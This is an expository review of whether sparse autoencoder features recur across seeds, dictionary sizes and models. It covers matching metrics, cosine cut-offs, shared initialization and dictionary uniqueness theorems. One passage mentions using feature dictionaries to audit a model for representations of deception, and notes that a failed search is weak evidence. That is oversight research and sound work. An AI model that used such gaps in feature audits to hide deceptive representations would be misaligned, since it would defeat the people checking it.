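# Do sparse autoencoder features recur across models and training runs?

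## What sparse dictionary features are and what it means for one to recur

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, the lists of numbers the larger network computes at each layer as it processes an input. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers interpret those directions as the larger network's features, the concepts or patterns it responds to, such as Arabic script, legal citations or words that begin with L. Since 2023 SAEs have been a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain networks by studying their internals. But both the SAE and the larger network start training from random numbers. If a second run gives a different list of features, it is unclear whether either list describes the network.

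### Superposition

Single neurons are mostly poor units for interpreting a network because they often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons instead of its own neuron.

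Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to store five artificial features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

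The drawback is that the directions overlap. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.31 (the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular). When one feature is fully active, each neighbour therefore looks active at 0.31 of full strength. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear readout can suppress interference this small, although the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the readout also shrinks the true values. Overlap is less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

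Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is still only a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their example has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The network's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so a polysemantic neuron can lower the loss even without superposition.

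### How an SAE works

If features are directions, reading a network becomes a search for the right directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state the assumption openly: each activation is a sum of a few unknown "ground truth" vectors, and the aim is a dictionary that contains a close copy of every one. An SAE looks for that dictionary with an encoder and a decoder:

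f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the activation, f is a list of mostly zero coefficients, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The vectors a and b are learned offsets. Each hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, owns one row of E (its encoder direction, which determines when it switches on) and one column of D (its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction). There are usually several times more latents than dimensions. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero, and training minimizes

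‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

the squared reconstruction error plus, in some variants, a penalty S on activity, weighted by λ.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose an SAE has three latents with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1), and zero offsets. The activation x = (3.8, 2.4) equals 2d₁ + 3d₂. The encoder cannot recover the 2 and the 3 by projecting x onto d₁ and d₂, which gives 3.8 and 4.2 because the two directions overlap. Encoder directions of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) correct for the overlap and give exactly 2 and 3. The third latent's encoder direction, (−1.33, 1), gives about −2.67, which σ sets to zero.

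But x also equals 3.8d₁ + 2.4d₃, which again uses two active latents and leaves no error. Many other activations and the form of the SAE's sparsity rule determine which decomposition it learns. SAE variants differ mainly in that rule.

A ReLU SAE keeps every positive value and is trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty). This penalty favors the first account above, which scores 5 against 6.2. Because it depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their number, it also pushes them below their proper values. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder vector at one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving its coefficients and doubling its decoder vectors, without changing the reconstruction.

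A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each input. With k = 1, the SAE in the example keeps the 3, discards the 2 and reconstructs (1.8, 2.4). A fixed k is awkward because some inputs contain more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, so for n inputs the SAE keeps the n × k largest values, however they are spread across the inputs. The SAE trained in the paper used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A threshold of 2.5 on the first latent would set the 2 to zero but leave any value above 2.5 unchanged. The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE counts active latents, regardless of their size.

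*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which change the reconstruction target. The first block of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, then the first two blocks together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums all these errors. Because the early blocks must reconstruct the whole activation with few latents, those latents tend to become general, and later ones can specialize. Reconstruction gets slightly worse as a result.

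### Latents, features and their order

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for what the unit represents, which is confusing when asking whether features recur. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use "latent" for a row of the encoder with its matching decoder vector, and "feature" for the concept that the latent may represent, whether or not a human can make sense of it. Each latent belongs to only one SAE, but two SAEs can share a feature if each has a latent that represents it.

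Comparing latent number 500 in one SAE with latent number 500 in another doesn't show whether a feature recurs, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Reordering the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's function unchanged. The three-latent example has six such orderings, and a dictionary of F latents has F factorial. Two dictionaries can therefore contain the same latents in different orders, so researchers must first pair up the latents by some measure of similarity. Matryoshka SAEs impose a partial order, but latents within a block remain interchangeable. In ReLU networks, scaling a unit's input up and its output down by the same factor also leaves the function unchanged, but the length-one rule for decoder directions removes this freedom.

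### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfect pairing would be problematic, because one concept can occupy different numbers of latents in different dictionaries. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller dictionary. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for "starts with L". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for lowercase l and another for uppercase L in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Bricken and colleagues found the same kind of splitting for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 feature. The one with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more.

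Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the SAE can use one latent instead of two by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" latent's decoder direction and keeping the general latent off. If the two underlying directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 and the reconstruction stays perfect. The general latent now means "starts with L, except lion", but you couldn't tell that from its most typical examples.

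Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one could fire only together with another, it merged the two in this way. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a "starts with S" latent that did not fire on the word "short", which had its own latent.

Absorption also complicates comparisons between dictionaries. In the lion example, if the "lion" latent has absorbed the letter in one dictionary but not in the other, the two "lion" latents' decoder directions would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. The two "starts with L" latents would have identical decoder directions, but only the one in the dictionary without absorption would fire on "lion".

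### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. With a full list, one could check every unit the model computes with, and so begin to argue that it will never deliberately deceive anyone. One of their working definitions included recurrence, since it defined a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues later conjectured that an idealized set of features exists, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be of unlimited size.

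Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further. Retraining tests uniqueness directly and also bears on completeness. An auditor might search a dictionary for a latent that tracks deception and find none. If another SAE, trained on the same activations with a different random seed, has one, the first search was very weak evidence that the model does not represent deception. This is a practical concern, because Paulo and Belrose found that two large SAEs trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

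Even perfect recurrence would not show that a dictionary is complete, because every run might miss the same feature. A dictionary can still be useful if its features recur poorly. Barez and colleagues recommend treating it as one valid approximate decomposition among several, which is a much weaker claim than calling it an inventory of the model's features.

### Four comparisons

The dictionary seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, is easy to confuse with the model seed, which sets the starting weights of the network whose activations the SAE takes as input. Changing the model seed means retraining the network and then training a new SAE for it.

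The cleanest experiment changes only the dictionary seed. The model and its activations stay the same, so any disagreement must arise in the SAE's training, though it may still reveal something about the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ask whether a feature that fails to recur is absent or whether the new SAE has described the same region of activation space with different directions, as d₁ and d₃ could replace d₁ and d₂ in the example above. Agreement shows that the training procedure finds a feature reliably, which could be because the activations have a strong structure there or because the procedure has a consistent bias, a possibility Bricken and colleagues concede. Agreement can also arise because SAEs were initialized with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in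 its public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that this explains the good matches Balagansky and colleagues reported between SAEs on adjacent layers.

With the model still fixed, researchers can change the dictionary's size or its training text. Dictionaries of different sizes should disagree somewhat even if the model has one true set of features, because larger dictionaries split features that smaller ones combine. A feature that recurs across very different sizes does not depend on how finely the SAE divides features. Training text matters because an SAE trained without Arabic is unlikely to learn a latent for Arabic script, however well the model represents it. The missing latent would reflect the SAE's training text and would not be evidence that the model lacks the feature.

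Comparing SAE features across models changes both the model and the dictionary. When a feature in one model has no good match in another, Bricken and colleagues point out, the models may have learned different features or the dictionaries may have split the same features differently. A low match is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two SAEs trained on the same model disagree. A high match is more informative because the feature recurs despite changes in both the model and the dictionary, but the two networks may still represent it differently. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge, and judge that there is less evidence for the strong kind. A match may also reflect the text more than anything the models learned. Gerasimov and colleagues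 cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs trained on untrained, randomly initialized language models still produced latents with plausible explanations.

The last comparison is between checkpoints of a single model, the copies that developers save during training. If a feature is found at every checkpoint after a certain point, that is decent evidence that the model acquired it and kept it. A feature that appears at one checkpoint and is missing from the next is much harder to interpret, because the model may have changed or the newly trained SAE may have learned a different dictionary. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint shows how much they disagree when the model has not changed. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that the model changed between checkpoints.

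## How features from two dictionaries are matched

To compare two dictionaries, researchers first compute the similarity between every latent in dictionary A and every latent in dictionary B, usually as the cosine between their decoder directions. They then use a rule to choose pairs of latents and summarize those pairs as a measure of recurrence. Studies differ in both the rule and the measure, so two papers can report very different recurrence for similar dictionaries.

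### Nearest neighbours

The simplest rule takes the largest entry in each row. The average of these maxima is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS(A → B) = (1/F) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i in A, d′ⱼ is that of latent j in B, and F is the number of latents in A. Suppose each dictionary has two latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
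| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, so the MMCS is 0.89. It would be the same if B2 were noise. Starting from B gives 0.875, because A1 is the nearest neighbour of both B1 and B2. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) deals with this asymmetry by averaging the scores from the two directions.

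Matching two latents to one can be right or wrong, depending on the question. Suppose dictionary A has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, and dictionary B has one latent for both. Matching both of A's latents to B's single latent describes the relationship fairly, but it overstates the agreement if the question is whether the two dictionaries contain the same list of features.

### One-to-one matching

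Hungarian matching gives each latent exactly one partner. Among all one-to-one assignments π, it finds the one with the largest total similarity:

max over π of Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

The example has two possible assignments. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, and swapping the partners gives 0.85 + 0.88 = 1.73. Hungarian matching therefore selects the second assignment, even though it separates the most similar pair in the table. The average matched cosine is 0.865, a little below the MMCS. It can never exceed the MMCS, because a latent's assigned partner can't be closer than its nearest neighbour.

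One-to-one matching pairs even latents that have no real counterpart, so researchers usually require a minimum cosine similarity. It also treats feature splitting as disagreement. If a small dictionary has one latent for base64 text and a larger one has three, at least two of the three can't be matched to a base64 latent. Between dictionaries of 512 and 16,384 latents, at least 15,872 latents in the larger one have no partner.

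For dictionaries of equal size, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching has made little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues applied both to SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small language model, and 97.8% of the features matched by either rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found that switching rules left their share of matched features essentially unchanged. Hungarian matching paired most features with their nearest neighbours, and the exceptions were features whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. The choice of rule is therefore unlikely to explain why papers disagree about how many features recur. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation, which matters in a study like that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs for their main experiment.

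Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose summarizing a one-to-one matching by its average, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/F) max over π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))|

PW-MCC compares directions, not activations, despite its name. It uses an absolute value because it comes from independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. In an SAE, however, the sign matters because coefficients are never negative, so two latents with opposite decoder directions push the reconstruction opposite ways. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated features in exactly opposite directions, and PW-MCC would count such a pair as a perfect match.

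### Checking the encoder too

Decoder cosines don't measure when a latent activates. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, a latent with decoder direction (1, 0) needed the encoder direction (1, −0.75) to correct for its overlap with the other latent's decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the other latent's decoder direction had been (0, 1), the encoder direction (1, 0) would have been enough. These two versions of the latent have identical decoder directions, but the cosine between their encoder directions is 0.8. On the activation (3.8, 2.4), the first version gives a coefficient of 2 and the second gives 3.8.

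Paulo and Belrose therefore run Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They call a feature shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They applied this rule to two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, a small model from EleutherAI. They found that 42% of the latents were shared. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest.

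Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is weak evidence by itself that two latents represent the same feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, the two matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosine similarities above 0.7. In one case, both matchings paired a ReLU latent that responded to medical words with one that responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

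The strict rule can also reject good matches, since a latent's encoder direction depends partly on which other latents are in its dictionary. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched latents between layers of Gemma 2 and got poor results using encoder weights alone. Using decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both. So when a pair fails the strict rule, it helps to know whether the encoder or the decoder caused the failure.

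### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Most of these studies use a cosine of 0.7 as the cut-off. This is generous, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Two latents in A could both match the same latent in B, on opposite sides of it, and be roughly perpendicular to each other. The two "lion" latents in the absorption example would also match, with a cosine of 0.71, even though only one of them had absorbed "starts with L".

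Random directions, on the other hand, almost never get this close in a large space. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, and Jedryszek and Crook give its typical size as √(2/(πd)), which is 0.03 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's smallest version. That is too low as a chance level for matching, because matching selects the best of thousands of candidates. The largest of F random cosines is roughly

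√(2 ln F / d)

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this gives about 0.16, which is a slight overestimate. The chance that any of the 268 million pairs reaches 0.7 is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Learned directions are not spread evenly over the whole space, which raises the chance level somewhat. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that even their least reproducible latents effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, and using that number in the formula gives a chance level of 0.2. As a more realistic control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cut-offs, a large share of the trained model's latents recurred in nearly every run, but very few of the random model's did. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain matches at 0.7 in a language model, though two matched features could still be related but different.

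Chance similarity is much higher in a space with few dimensions. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, and scored each SAE by the mean absolute cosine similarity between its features and the known ones under the best one-to-one matching. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a ReLU SAE scored 0.63. Sixteen random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU SAE barely beat chance.

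The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many latents count as shared. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Under the strict rule, 72.8% of latents were shared at a cut-off of 0.3, 49.5% at 0.5 and 18.2% at 0.7. The ranking of SAE types seems less sensitive to the cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the cut-off stricter, recurrence fell for every type, but the types stayed in the same order.

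Some evidence suggests that 0.7 is a sensible cut-off. Paulo and Belrose found that their matched pairs formed two clusters, one with high cosines and one with low, so a cut-off between them is less arbitrary than it would be if the cosines were spread smoothly. In one pair with a cosine of 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In another with a cosine of 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. But they chose their low-cosine examples to show a latent with a good explanation next to one with a poor one, so these pairs can't show how often meanings differ below the cut-off.

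### Shares and averages

Some papers report the share of latents that pass a cut-off and others report an average cosine. Both lie between 0 and 1, but neither can be converted into the other. For example, an average matched cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair is at 0.80, in which case 100% pass a cut-off of 0.7. It could also mean that a third are at 1.00 and the rest are just below 0.70, in which case only a third pass. Conversely, if 30% of pairs pass, the average absolute cosine could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79. The two measures are even less closely related under the strict rule, because a pair with a perfect decoder cosine can still fail on its encoder.

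The choice of matching measure matters for one of the main disagreements in the literature. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations and present this as a reply to pessimism about reproducibility. They cite the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found as part of the evidence for that pessimism. They attribute the 30% to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs. Both numbers may be right, because they come from different models and dictionaries, and one is an average cosine while the other is the share of features that match under the strict rule.

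Jedryszek and Crook show how far the measures can diverge on the same dictionaries. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using three seeds. In some runs they added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. These are the results for SAEs whose decoders started as copies of their encoders:

| Measure | No weight penalty | L2 weight penalty |
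|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.478 | 0.386 |
| Latents with a maximum cosine above 0.7 | 48.3% | 42.9% |
| Latents shared under the strict rule | 1.7% | 12.5% |

Reproducibility appears slightly worse with the penalty on the first two measures, but seven times better on the third. The result also depends on which latents are counted. The penalty leaves many latents useless, and counting only those whose own encoder and decoder directions still roughly agree raises the 12.5% in the last row to 22.5%.

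### Matching by activations

Instead of comparing weights, researchers can run the same text through both SAEs and see which latents respond together. If f and g are the activations of two latents on the same tokens, with means f̄ and ḡ, their activation correlation is

r = E[(f − f̄)(g − ḡ)] / (sd(f) · sd(g))

where E is the average over tokens and sd is the standard deviation. These correlations fill the same kind of table as the cosines, and either matching rule can then be applied to it.

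Some studies don't subtract the means and use E[fg] / √(E[f²] E[g²]) instead. The difference is negligible for latents that rarely fire but can be large for latents that fire often. For example, two latents that each fire on a random half of tokens, independently and always at the same strength, have a correlation of 0 but score 0.5 by this formula.

Comparing latents by their activations can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them by their decoder directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. The first case can arise from splitting, where two latents have the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. The second would arise if both SAEs had the same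 pair of perpendicular decoder directions, and all four latents always fired together, at the same strength, on names of cities. The first latent in one SAE and the second in the other would then have identical activations but perpendicular decoder directions.

Activation measures also depend on the text that researchers choose, though the effect was small in tests by Suvorikova and colleagues. They compared five SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories, using an optimal-transport measure that lets each latent divide its weight among several counterparts. The average discrepancy between the SAEs was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. In three larger models, with ten seeds each, they found no clear difference between the two topics.

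Too little text is a more serious problem. If two latents each fire only once in a sample, and on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared two Pythia models using 30,000 tokens, in which a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, so a rare latent had many chances to correlate perfectly with another by accident.

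Cosines and correlations don't test whether two latents have the same function in the model, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting in how many matched pairs removing either latent has the same effect on the model's output.

### Matching across models

Activation correlation is usually the only one of these measures that can be used between different models. Decoder directions have 512 numbers in Pythia 70M and 768 in Pythia 160M, so the cosine between them is undefined. When two models have the same width, the cosine can be computed, but it is not a meaningful comparison because each model learns its own coordinate system.

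Cosine similarity can match the wrong features when one model's activations are rotated relative to the other's. For example, suppose a model has two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a copy's activations are rotated by 90 degrees and its later layers are adjusted to undo the rotation, the copy behaves identically, but its features are in the directions (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each original feature has a cosine similarity of 0 with its own copy. The original's second feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with the copy of the first, so nearest-neighbour matching would pair these two different features as a perfect match.

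Activation correlation avoids this because rotating a model's activations and its SAE together does not change which tokens a latent fires on. But both models must process the same text, divided into the same tokens. If a word is two tokens in one model and three in the other, their activations on it can't be paired token by token. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. This limited them mostly to related models, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Google's Gemma.

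The study first paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart in the other model, allowing several latents to share one. It then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common. For the main results, it also removed the many-to-one pairs. This left about 10–30% of pairs, typically 20%. It then compared the geometry of the two sets of remaining latents using SVCCA and RSA, which are unaffected by rotation. The high similarity it reports therefore applies to a selected minority of latents, and is weak evidence of what share of features the models have in common.

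### Shared starting weights

Latents from two SAEs can also match because both SAEs started from the same random weights. Ordinary training does not change a latent that never fires, so two SAEs with the same seed could both keep its starting direction. The pair would then have a cosine of 1 even though neither SAE learned that direction from data. Latents that fire rarely could show a weaker version of the same effect.

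The best-known method this may affect is SAE Match, which Balagansky and colleagues introduced to follow features from one layer of Gemma 2 to the next. Decoder cosines can be meaningful between neighbouring layers because a transformer's layers all add to the same running vector, so they largely share a coordinate system. SAE Match finds the one-to-one assignment of features that minimises the total squared difference between their weights. For unit-length decoder directions, the squared difference is 2 − 2cos, so this is the same as Hungarian matching on cosines.

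Balagansky and colleagues then multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's JumpReLU threshold and divided the encoder weights by the same number. This step, called parameter folding, leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the lengths of the decoder directions reflect the growth of activations from layer to layer. It improved the matches, as measured by a language model's comparison of written descriptions of the paired latents. Almost no pairs had the same description in the first ten layers. In later layers, features remained recognizable for about five layers.

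These SAEs came from Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose suspect they match well because they share a seed. Their remark about the shared seed is based on personal communication with Google DeepMind's interpretability team and appears to be the only published source for it.

As a baseline, Balagansky and colleagues left the latents in their original order, and the error was high. This is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, because if latents had stayed close to their starting directions, latent 500 in one layer would usually match latent 500 in the next. But the average error could be high even if a sizeable minority of latents kept their places. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that matches between layers can be real. In GPT-2, they found these matches mostly among features that also recur across seeds, whereas matches left over from initialization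 should be most common among latents that training barely changed. Repeating SAE Match on SAEs with different seeds would test this directly.

The same problem may affect the study by Ghosh and colleagues. They give the index numbers of three matched pairs, and in two of these the number is the same in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, this would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had been different. Using one seed is a reasonable control in a study of training data, but the resulting shares are not comparable with shares between different seeds.

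A common starting direction might also help explain why so many of the latents had the same partner in both matchings but a low cosine. Pair 2782, for example, had an average cosine below 0.2 and two different descriptions. But in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09, so a slight remaining similarity to a common starting direction could be enough to produce the same pair in both matchings.

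Some training methods, such as archetypal SAEs, deliberately build in agreement by tying decoder directions to the data. To measure the effect of the dictionary seed alone, Gerasimov and colleagues gave every SAE the same activations in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

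## When theory says two dictionaries should agree

Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same activations will learn the same features if only one dictionary fits those activations well and training reliably finds it. Either condition can fail. Older work on sparse dictionary learning established when the dictionary is unique, and several recent papers adapt those results to SAEs.

### The spark condition

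In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation (3.8, 2.4) was equal to both 2d₁ + 3d₂ and 3.8d₁ + 2.4d₃. Two answers were possible because the three directions are linearly dependent: 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₃ − d₂ = 0. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, which is 3 here. If two different sums of at most k directions give the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives a dependent set of at most 2k directions. Every activation therefore has at most one decomposition into k or fewer directions exactly when

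spark(D) > 2k

The example satisfies this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. In d dimensions the spark can't exceed d + 1, and random directions almost always reach that maximum. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a spark of 769 would allow up to 384 active latents per input, many more than a typical TopK SAE uses.

The spark condition makes the coefficients unique only for a known dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer to show when the dictionary itself is unique. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the same activations exactly, with at most k active latents for each activation. If the activations are varied enough, the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their directions.

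The reason is easiest to see for k = 2. Activations that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those that combine features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet only along the line through feature 1. Any other dictionary that reproduces all these activations using two active latents for each must have the same planes, so it must also have a latent along that line.

"Varied enough" is a heavy requirement. For a dictionary of F latents, the theorem guarantees uniqueness from a suitably chosen set of

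k · C(F, k)²

activations, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of F. The synthetic test by Song and colleagues from the previous section had k = 3 and F = 16, for which C(16, 3) = 560 and the formula gives 940,800. They used 50,000 samples, about a nineteenth of that, and a TopK SAE still recovered the true features almost perfectly. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. For one of their SAEs on a real language model, with 16,384 latents and k = 20, the formula gives about 10¹³³ activations. They trained it on 500 million tokens, so the theorem can't explain whatever agreement they found there.

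### Does TopK training meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. The TopK rule enforces k-sparsity, and the loss pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. They rely on what they call the round-trip property for the spark condition. This property requires the encoder to recover any k-sparse list of coefficients from the activation that the decoder produces from it. If the spark were 2k or less, two different k-sparse lists would produce the same activation, and the encoder could return only one of them.

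The proof is correct, but if k is 2 or more, no ordinary SAE with more latents than dimensions can fully satisfy the round-trip property. The encoder computes each coefficient as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. For a latent's coefficient to be right whichever other latent is active, its encoder direction must be perpendicular to every decoder direction except its own. All F latents can meet this condition only if their decoder directions are linearly independent, which is impossible in a space with fewer than F dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the encoder direction (1, −0.75) was perpendicular to d₂ but not to d₃, so it would give d₁ a coefficient of 0.25 instead of 1 on the activation d₁ + d₃.

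This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, and random dictionaries satisfy the spark condition. But it means that the simple encoders SAEs use cannot compute the exact codes in the theorem, and that agreement between real SAEs must depend on less strict conditions.

### Synthetic tests with known features

In the 16-feature test, Song and colleagues built each activation from three of the features, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. Both SAEs had the right number of latents, and the TopK SAE had the right k. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the ReLU SAE 0.63. For both types of SAE, the PW-MCC between runs across five seeds ended close to the score against the true features.

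Since both types of SAE were trained on data from the same dictionary, the gap must come from their objectives or their optimization. But the test was harder for the ReLU SAE if the experiment's TopK encoder kept the sign of each coefficient, as the one in the paper's proofs does. Normally distributed coefficients are negative half the time, and 16 ReLU latents can't represent 16 features with both signs because they can't go negative.

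Agreement falls when the dictionary has the wrong size, even with the right k:

| True features | Latents | k | Match with the true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 features, an SAE finds nearly all the features, and its spare latents become near-copies that differ from run to run. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't always mean that the SAEs have missed features.

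With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores are less impressive than they look. If these activations had 20 dimensions, as in closely related runs in the same paper, 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against the true features and a little over 0.5 against another set of 80 random directions.

A language model's dictionary may be too large for some features and too small for others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten clusters and made the most common cluster ten times as likely to occur as the rarest. The number of latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's probability to the power 1.34, which would give the most common cluster about 22 times as many latents as the rarest. Recovery was also better in the common clusters.

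They also varied k, using 40 features with eight active at a time. Recovery was best at k = 8, fell sharply below that and declined slowly above it, so they suggest erring high, with k at 1.2 to 1.5 times the best estimate. The uniqueness theorem can't account for this result, because it requires a spark above 16 when k = 8, and the activations had only eight dimensions, which limits the spark to at most 9.

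### Atomic features

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and most SAEs are probably too small to hold them all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore ask what an undersized dictionary should learn. Their theory starts from one postulate, that every activation is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

where the columns of A are M fixed directions, the atoms, and z(x) contains non-negative coefficients, at most K of which are active. They also require ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is a stronger form of the spark condition, which only requires that Av is not zero. It rules out near-copies: two latents with a cosine of 0.99 would force γ down to 0.1 or less.

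Their first theorem compares the atoms with every other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly and meets the same condition. None can do so with fewer than K active latents, and any dictionary with fewer than M latents in total must sometimes activate at least 2K. Peng and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a vocabulary that merges "tree" and "sidewalk" into one word. This saves a word, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the merged one and another that means "no sidewalk".

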